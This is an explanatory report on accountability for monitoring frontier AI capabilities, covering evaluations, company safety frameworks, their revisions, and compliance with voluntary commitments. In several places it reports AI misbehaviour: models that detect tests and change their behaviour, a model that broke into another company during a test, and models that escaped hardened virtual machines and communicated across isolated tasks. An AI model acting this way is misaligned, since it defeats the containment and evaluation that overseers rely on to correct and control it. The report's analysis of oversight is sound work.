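# Who Is Accountable for Monitoring the Capabilities of Frontier AI

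## What does it mean to be accountable for monitoring AI capabilities?

Capability monitoring is the ongoing work of finding out what an AI model can do, before and after its release, and reporting the results to people who can act on them. It matters most for the strongest models. A model that can repair software can usually also attack it, and a model that helps a biologist may also help someone make a weapon. The companies that build these models do most of the testing. Government bodies in the United States and Britain and a few independent organisations also test some models, but they mostly depend on the companies for access.

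Someone can monitor AI capabilities without having to answer for that work. A few terms from AI testing and one definition from the study of public administration help show where this happens.

### The terms of testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of promises that sixteen companies made at the summit, similarly describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Because the definition is relative, an unchanged model can drop off the frontier when a competitor releases a better one, and it can still do whatever harm it could do before.

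A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make a biological weapon. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, not whether its safeguards hold. Evaluators typically give the model a set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer network, and count how many it completes.

A model's score depends on how hard the evaluators try. A model may fail a task when it gets one attempt and a bare instruction, then manage it with software tools, more time and ten attempts. Trying to bring out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation. Elicitation is never perfect, so a low score is weak evidence that the model can't do the task, since the testers may not have found the way to get it done.

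Safeguards also lower the score. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters. Suppose a model refuses 90 out of 100 hacking tasks and completes 8 of the 10 it attempts, for a score of 8 percent. Without the refusals, it might complete 80 of the 100. A casual user would get roughly the lower figure, but a determined user who found a way round the refusals, or a thief who copied the model and removed them, would get the higher one. Developers also need the higher figure to decide how strong the safeguards should be, because they can't work that out from a test that already relies on them. So developers frequently give versions with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI (now CAISSI), the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency.

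A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer should apply stronger precautions. The Seoul signatories made a more flexible commitment. They promised to name the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", and they may define that point by capability, by estimated risk or by the safeguards in place. A model that crosses a capability threshold may never cross one based on risk if the company believes its own safeguards are adequate.

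### Eight steps from a question to a check

Monitoring a dangerous capability takes eight pieces of work:

1. Decide what to measure. Nobody can test for everything.
2. Set a threshold, preferably before anyone has seen a score.
3. Get access to the model, in the right version and early enough.
4. Run the tests, with serious elicitation.
5. Interpret the results, including how far to trust them.
6. Decide what to do: release, delay, restrict or add safeguards.
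7. Report the results and the decision to the people who need them.
8. Check that somebody carried the decision out.

Companies do not always follow this order, but a failure at an early step undermines the later ones. Even excellent tests do not help if they measure the wrong ability, and a wise decision has no effect if nobody implements it.

Different parties also control different parts of the process. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) distinguishes the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and argues that no structure connects them. That is slightly overstated, because testing agreements now connect some builders with some checkers. However, the authority to stop has mostly stayed with the companies.

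### Accountability as a relation

"Accountability" is hard to define. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He wanted to find out whether the European Union really lacked accountability, so he needed a definition that an arrangement could fail to meet.

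His definition has two parties, an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a minister, a court, an audit office or a company's board. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

All of these parts have to be present. A company that posts its test results online is transparent but not thereby accountable, because no particular body has to read them or can demand a better explanation. A company that consults experts before writing its safety policy is inviting participation, which comes before the conduct, while accountability mostly comes after it. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and this possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. The consequences can be mild, such as bad publicity or a resignation, and they can come from somebody other than the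 forum. Many audit offices, for example, can expose waste but must leave punishment to parliament. A government laboratory with no power to block a release could work in the same way, provided that somebody with power acts on its findings.

Bovens's account leaves room for promises that no law requires. His examples of obligations include self-imposed ones, such as voluntary audits, and he allows for "horizontal" accountability, in which the actor feels a moral duty towards people who have no formal power over it. But he doubts that reporting to the public at large usually amounts to full accountability, since the public often has no means of judging or sanctioning. He also insists that the actor must feel obliged to come forward, and not be free to give whatever account it likes. Company promises do not clearly meet this last condition. The Seoul signatories, for example, said that their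 approaches might change, and undertook to explain the changes publicly.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, reduces the definition of accountability to three conditions (information, debate and judgment) and applies them to existing arrangements for governing AI. Medical devices that contain AI rate well because the US Food and Drug Administration reviews evidence before a device reaches the market, questions manufacturers, and can order a recall. COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, rates worse because trade secrecy blocks the information and there is no regular forum where the developer has to explain errors. These are one analyst's ratings, but they show that the definition can be used to distinguish a working arrangement from a weak one.

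Accountability differs from responsibility for a task. An engineer who runs a hacking test is responsible for running it properly. The board of directors may never see the test, yet it may have to explain to a regulator why nobody ran it. (English is unusual in having two words here. Bovens notes that French, Spanish and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability".)

Legal liability, meaning exposure to a penalty or a claim for compensation under the law, is narrower still. A court is only one of the forums that Bovens lists, alongside political, administrative, professional and social ones. A developer that skips a test may owe no money if no harm results, but a forum could still demand to know why it skipped the test. A company can also settle a lawsuit and pay without explaining anything.

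### The problem of many hands

When a large organisation does damage, a forum often can't work out whom to question. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. The two traditional answers are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility, and proposed judging individuals by what they caused and by whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

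Companies have the same problem, and *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) examines the excuses it produces. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in a large organisation, but accepting it as an excuse would excuse everyone, leaving nobody responsible for something that somebody did. Thompson therefore counts a person's act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had nobody else been ready to do the same. Ignorance also fails as an excuse when an executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A tight deadline, for instance, makes it foreseeable that people will cut corners on safety.

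The blame that individuals deserve may still add up to much less than the harm. Thompson proposes naming particular people in advance to oversee how the organisation works, so that everyone knows who is accountable if that oversight is neglected. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because people learn how an organisation really works by being close to it. Thompson admits that the remedy also adds to the number of people who share responsibility.

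Some philosophers think the problem is overstated. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that claims of a shortfall "in principle" are made too quickly, and that much of the apparent shortfall comes from the method of analysis. They may be right about moral philosophy, but a board or a regulator has the more practical difficulty of reconstructing who knew what, and a better theory of causation cannot replace missing records.

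### A high score two weeks before launch

Larkfield, an invented American company, plans to release a model on the 15th of the month. On the 1st, its testers finish a hacking evaluation in which the model must take over a practice network, modelled on a hospital's, without human help. Larkfield's safety framework, its published policy on thresholds and precautions, sets the threshold at success in half of all attempts. The model, with its refusals removed, succeeds in 11 out of 20.

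Months earlier, someone on the safety team chose to measure network intrusion. That person should have told the executives what this left out, such as the ability to find unknown flaws in widely used software. If nobody chooses carefully, an omission is very hard to notice later, because an untested ability has no score and can't cross a threshold. The executives who approved the framework are accountable for the threshold, and they should have explained it to the board and published their reasons. If nobody had set one, Larkfield's staff would now be arguing about what counts as dangerous with a launch date approaching.

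Larkfield's own testers have the version of the model without refusals. Government testers will get it only if someone at Larkfield tells them about the model and offers access. An offer made today would leave them less than half of the thirty days that the current US arrangement allows for. If nobody offers, they will first see the model when everybody else does. The testing team was responsible for running the tests, and it must give the score to someone who can change the launch, not only to its own manager. If the team had skipped the tests or left the refusals on, the executives might have mistaken a missing or very low score for good news.

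The next step is interpreting the result, which is harder than it looks. Eleven successes in 20 attempts is 55 percent, but with so few attempts the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 34 to 74 percent. The product manager can argue that the model is really below the line, and the head of testing that it is far above. Forty more attempts with the same success rate would narrow the interval only to about 42 to 67 percent. The model's true ability could also be higher than any of these figures suggest because, as Rost notes, recent models can detect that they are in a test and adjust their behaviour. Someone with no stake in the launch date has to write down one interpretation, including any doubts, and give it to the decision-maker, who would otherwise be free to pick the most convenient one.

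The chief executive could delay, release the model only to people who defend networks, add safeguards, or go ahead. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask Larkfield who can refuse the release and who is accountable for approving it. They want the answer to be a named person, and the testers, the product team and the board need to know who that is. If nobody decides anything, the model goes out on the 15th as planned. At most of the other steps, too, the launch stays on schedule if nobody acts.

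Suppose the chief executive keeps the release date and orders a new filter to block hacking requests. They must report the score, and their reasons for going ahead, to the board and to government testers. If nobody reports this, hospitals lose the chance of a warning. Finally, someone who did not build the filter must confirm that it works in the released version and tell the board. Without that check, everyone may be relying on a filter that the engineers postponed.

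Three months later, criminals use the model to break into a real hospital, and it emerges that the filter never covered business customers. The testers reported the score, and the chief executive ordered a filter. The engineers had a deadline, the board heard nothing, and the government testers had no power to intervene. Each of these accounts may be true, which is the problem of many hands. On Bovens's definition, the people accountable are those who must explain themselves to someone who can impose consequences. The chief executive is accountable to the board, which can dismiss them. There may be nobody accountable for the missing check, because Larkfield never assigned it. That is an accountability gap, meaning a part of the monitoring work for which nobody must explain a failure or nobody can impose a consequence. An overseer of the kind Thompson describes, appointed before the 1st, would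 have closed the gap.

The public promises and government arrangements relevant to such a case are all recent. On 21 July 2023, the White House announced that seven companies had promised internal and external security testing before release (ANSI, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). The sixteen companies made their Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024 (British government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). On 29 August 2024, in the first US testing agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, access to major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary government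 access to models with advanced hacking ability (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact on internal controls and outside audits that Trump called morally binding (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

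## What do developers measure, and who in the company answers for it?

Only one threshold in Larkfield's safety framework mattered, the one for hacking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frameworks with several thresholds, and each company judges for itself whether a model has crossed one. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, call this self-assessment fast but point out that it "lacks independent verification".

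### What the frameworks track

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. The first covers helping someone with a basic science degree make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the second covers helping experts develop a new one. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could commit catastrophic sabotage. The fourth covers automated research, especially on AI itself.

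In Anthropic's list, a model reaches the threshold for new weapons if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits such projects. For example, a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs would, without AI, have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. A model that lets the team manage without one, from design to release, has reached the threshold. The list has no separate threshold for hacking, although hacking is the focus of Executive Order 14409.

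The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks model capabilities in hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. A model is Critical in hacking if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them.

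The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might resist human control. A model reaches the AI research threshold if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The company also sets lower alert thresholds, so that a test should give some warning before a model reaches the main ones.

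Developers track different abilities, and the risks alone don't explain why. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, saying it would address the issue through its usage rules. Five months later, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list. Whether a developer must test a new model for this ability under its own framework therefore varies by company.

Someone has to judge whether the scores add up to the capability, because none of these thresholds is itself a test score like Larkfield's 50 percent. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, explaining that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It now argues from all the evidence, which probably produces better assessments, but checking whether an argument satisfies a definition is much harder for an outsider than comparing a score with a number.

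### Who decides, and what the board sees

When Anthropic releases a model, it publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests and their results. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report on its models as a whole. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or release models.

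The board receives the decision, the report and the internal criticism afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects a majority of the board. Neither has a veto under the policy at that stage, though a board can always question or dismiss a chief executive. However, both must approve the report if a major reason for going ahead is an argument about marginal risk, meaning the claim that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are already available. The policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role.

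OpenAI tests each frontier model before releasing it. Under the April 2025 edition of its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. In 2024, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that a board committee would have authority to delay launches. Google DeepMind has committed to testing its strongest models regularly. Its framework leaves the response to internal councils at Google DeepMind and Google, not to the board of their parent company, Alphabet.

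On paper, each company has someone who must explain a decision to someone else. But at Anthropic and OpenAI, the person who makes the final decision is also responsible for revenue and launch dates. Anthropic offsets this a little by letting staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, allowing complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to go to a board member, and giving the board a quarterly summary.

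### From a test result to a release: Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic, for example, considers its threshold for automated AI research met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. In this second case, automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed up further.

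"Double" here means fitting two normal years of gains into one. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and make their methods three times as efficient, the gain is ninefold. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that the speed-up was less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read the unredacted version and calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would give a gain of about 76-fold, compared with 81-fold for a factor of two. Probably no one can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell the two apart. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore called it plausible that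 Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The review agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low.

Outsiders can't settle the matter from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers go faster.

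Claude Mythos 5.2 came next. In the system card, dated 9 November, Anthropic said that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. The company did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and released it. On 10 November, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, the company said that it had met the threshold after all, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

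Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about a trend. But a reader who checked only the system card would have missed the more important one, and Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic was also more candid in the prospectus about the limits of its monitoring. In the first version, it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which may be why Anthropic described its monitoring most plainly there.

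Meeting the threshold triggers outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such capable models. It also triggers a set of company plans, such as logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for sabotage or security threats. It does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later announced, on 30 November, a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

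### How the companies have rewritten their rules

Anthropic has revised its policy seven times since the start of 2025. It keeps a public log of the changes and its reasons for them (Anthropic, 2026), which makes it the easiest company to criticise on this point. The table lists the most important revisions.

| Version | Looser | Tighter | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | No longer promises to define tests for the next safety level by the time models reach the current one | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Capabilities do not fall neatly into levels |
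| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders | | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger from weapons advice was misuse by many people |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No longer promises to pause if its safeguards are inadequate, whatever rivals do | Regular Risk Reports, public safety goals and some outside review | A careful company that paused alone would leave careless ones to set the pace |
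| 3.2, April 2026 | | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | None given in the log |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Research threshold not met if AI only offsets a slowdown; fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 staff, not all cleared staff | Must disclose that it has made redactions | The threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement; the company is growing and some information is very sensitive |

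Anthropic added the insider exemption in version 2.2, eight days before it put the security standard into effect. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, objected that the company had weakened its requirements just before it had to meet them. Anthropic's reason for the exemption is sound for weapons advice, because many people using an unguarded model are more dangerous than one employee who steals it. Still, a company about to miss a standard should not be the only one that can change it.

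In a similar but smaller case in 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, reported the lapse, and extended the deadline to six months. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. That may well be right, and the lapse was trivial, but nobody outside the company had to agree to the extension.

Version 3.0 was the largest change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee expected the move away from "hard commitments"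 to upset some people, but noted that the company had always been free to revise the policy.

That defence is accurate but rather damaging, because it implies that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. The new version is more candid and gives outsiders more to read, but it sets no point at which the company must stop regardless of what its rivals do. The public goals are not binding, and Anthropic grades them itself. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic marked one of them, an automated method for finding ways round its biological weapons filters, as complete on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

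The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework dropped persuasion and reduced the number of risk levels. The company said it wanted clearer, more workable criteria. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that it had also quietly stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are versions given extra training for a particular purpose. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that by December 2025 the company was planning as though any new model might pose a "high" risk, which is stricter than waiting for a test to prove it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

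In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of further training. The 2025 editions of its framework have no such fixed schedule, but they add manipulation as a risk and expand the coverage of models that might undermine human control.

### If a rival relaxes

All three companies have written rules that depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

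Anthropic instead lists the situations in which it will be strict. If it has a clear lead in developing a model that meets the research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to. In the remaining case, a close race against at least one careless rival, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

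That is also the most likely case. Anthropic admits that it will often not know enough about its competitors to tell which situation it is in, and the two strict promises require "clear" or "strong" evidence. Its argument for conditions has some merit for a pause, which is expensive and might achieve little if no other developer joins. The argument is much weaker for testing and reporting, which cost far less and are useful even if nobody else does them. Anthropic seems to accept this, because it has kept its Risk Reports unconditional.

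### In use before outsiders can test

Developers may use a model inside the company for months before release, often to write software and run experiments. Monitoring that begins at release misses this internal deployment. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5. Staff were already using the stronger one, "Model 2", heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Government testers mainly examine models that are about to be released. Anthropic now gives a few outside evaluators employee-like access, but most outsiders know only what it publishes.

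Anthropic's reporting rules cover an internal model only if the company decides that it could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model doing large-scale research with full autonomy. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision. A Risk Report describes the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. If Anthropic makes no such decision, a model that staff start using the day after that date could therefore go about seven months without appearing in a report.

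Safeguards inside a company can also fail for a long time without anyone outside knowing. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that filters against biological weapons advice had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The gap lasted 11 months, and Anthropic downgraded a verdict it had published in February. Larkfield's filter, which never covered business customers, had a similar gap. Anthropic reported the failure, as its policy requires when it departs from the safeguards it has described, but an independent check would ideally have found it in the first week.

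Other companies' rules on internal use are uneven. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal duties. The framework covers models used outside the company, but covers internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk is that a model evades human oversight. Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it would extend its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. The UK AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", but it offered expertise and did not seek to impose requirements. The institute also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that newer models are becoming harder to assess from their visible reasoning.

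### OpenAI's pauses and its safety cases

OpenAI has twice stopped work on models that it had not released. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some training. One reason was that an OpenAI model had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. The other was an unreleased model called Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined that Astra posed a Critical hacking risk, the level at which the framework committed the company to pausing development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited only "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The company was obliged to pause only if Astra was confirmed to have crossed the threshold; otherwise the decision was at its discretion. OpenAI has since released models under the Astra name.

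At about the same time, Anthropic was arguing that it did not need to pause as long as its own safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Two companies with similarly capable models had considered similar dangers and reached opposite decisions, and no outside body was responsible for judging which was right.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, gives a longer account of the company's autumn. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains frontier models with no live internet connection and has its strongest models constantly look for ways out. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before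 it moves from research to staff use and another before it is released to the public. The first review is more significant because it requires a decision at a point where many companies have simply started using the model.

The reviews are meant to draw on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long relied on them. Unlike an ordinary test report, a safety case requires the developer to show why the model is safe, and a lack of evidence of danger is not enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, during the pause, says that the company should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. The initial guidelines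 cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", since each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before.

It had good reason to be modest. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that when the company set its own models to attack the new containment, they escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. The company published those findings on 23 October, three weeks after the pause ended.

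## Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks, but many have also made promises to governments. The leading developers have kept the most visible of these promises by testing their models, reporting many of the results and publishing frameworks. The other signatories have kept their promises much less consistently. Some of the most important promises, such as guarding models against theft, are very hard for outsiders to check.

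### What the companies promised

The table sets out the promises to the White House and those made at the Seoul summit.

| | White House, July 2023 | White House, September 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signatories | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu |
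| Joined later | Apple (July 2024) | | 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia |
| Models covered | More powerful than the current industry frontier | More powerful than the company's own best model | As capable as the most advanced models, or more so |
| Duration | Until regulations cover the same issues | The same | No end date |

In the White House's September *Voluntary AI Commitments*, companies promise internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model) for every major public release within scope. They promise to pay particular attention to weapons, hacking, control of physical systems and a model's ability to copy itself. They also promise to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations, but they may withhold results on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose.

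The wording on scope leaves some large gaps. If the "current industry frontier" in the July version moves with the industry, a company that stays slightly behind the leader could keep releasing models without ever being required to test them. The September version closes that gap by comparing each model with the company's own best, but it excludes a cheaper model that is a little weaker than the flagship, even if it is nearly as good at hacking. The red-teaming promise also covers only public releases, not internal deployment.

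It is also unclear whether the White House commitments still apply. The companies intended to keep them until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, but the text does not specify whose regulations. Europe and California now have laws on frontier AI, so a company could argue that its promises have lapsed.

The Seoul signatories went further, promising to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Under the accountability heading in the AGORA copy of the text, the companies promise only to assign roles and resources internally, and nobody outside the companies has the task of questioning them.

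### Scoring the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked all sixteen signatories. Using the original wording, they turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company does external red-teaming and whether it reports its safety evaluations. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

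The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30 (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed about a year after the others, came last with 13 percent.

The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored an average of 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45. Two extra months can hardly explain the gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, matches the scores more closely than the date of signing does. Its six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the forum, scored 37 percent, below the later group's average.

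Companies scored lowest on their promise to prevent the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. The next lowest average was 34 percent, for the promise to reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

The results on testing were also uneven. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could point to red-teaming that covered every risk area in the commitments. They were also the only two with evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Every company, however, reported what its models could do, which also helps to advertise them.

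All of these scores measure public disclosure, so they can be a poor guide to what a company does. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged the companies to publish much. A company could guard its weights very well, sensibly say little about how, and score zero. It could also earn a point with a statement that nobody had checked. Larkfield could have earned one for reporting its hacking test, whether or not anyone acted on the result. The researchers also gave credit for a useful step when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

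Several companies received full marks for the promise to label AI-generated sound and images because they make no models that produce either, and so could not break it. Suppose a company scored 11 points out of 30, or 37 percent, and got four of those points for promises it could not break. Without those four questions, it would have scored 7 out of 26, or 27 percent. The average for promises that required some effort is therefore probably below 53 percent.

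We also can't tell from the scores whether the promises changed anything, since a company may have been testing its models anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, describing what they did about each part. This would take little effort and would at least give critics specific claims to dispute.

Companies that score well on keeping old promises do not necessarily become more open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* covers a wider range of disclosures, including training data. Among the six companies in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second place in 2023 to sixth in 2025, and Anthropic rose from fifth to second.

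### Who met the Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check because it had a deadline. On 19 February 2025, nine days after that deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the original sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-minus, and six companies received an F.

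The record looks better if one only counts documents. A March 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from nine of the original sixteen companies and a draft from xAI. xAI issued its full version that August, six months late. The Midas Project also judged the contents of the frameworks, so it faulted Meta even though Meta is on METR's list.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published frameworks, including the latecomers Magic and Nvidia. According to METR, six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures, presumably including those two, and notes that none of the three Chinese signatories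 had published. According to the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard for nine companies, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework more than a year after the deadline.

A published framework may still omit much of what the company promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks. Nine contained capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting development, and seven included a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities in testing. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had no capability thresholds. The Seoul text allows other kinds of threshold, so this is not automatically a breach, but it makes the promise harder to apply to a test result.

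Even a complete framework can be too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has followed it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the same twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They concluded that vague wording made it difficult to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. Outside checks on compliance remain limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), partly because the frameworks are recent, little information is public and no standard audit exists.

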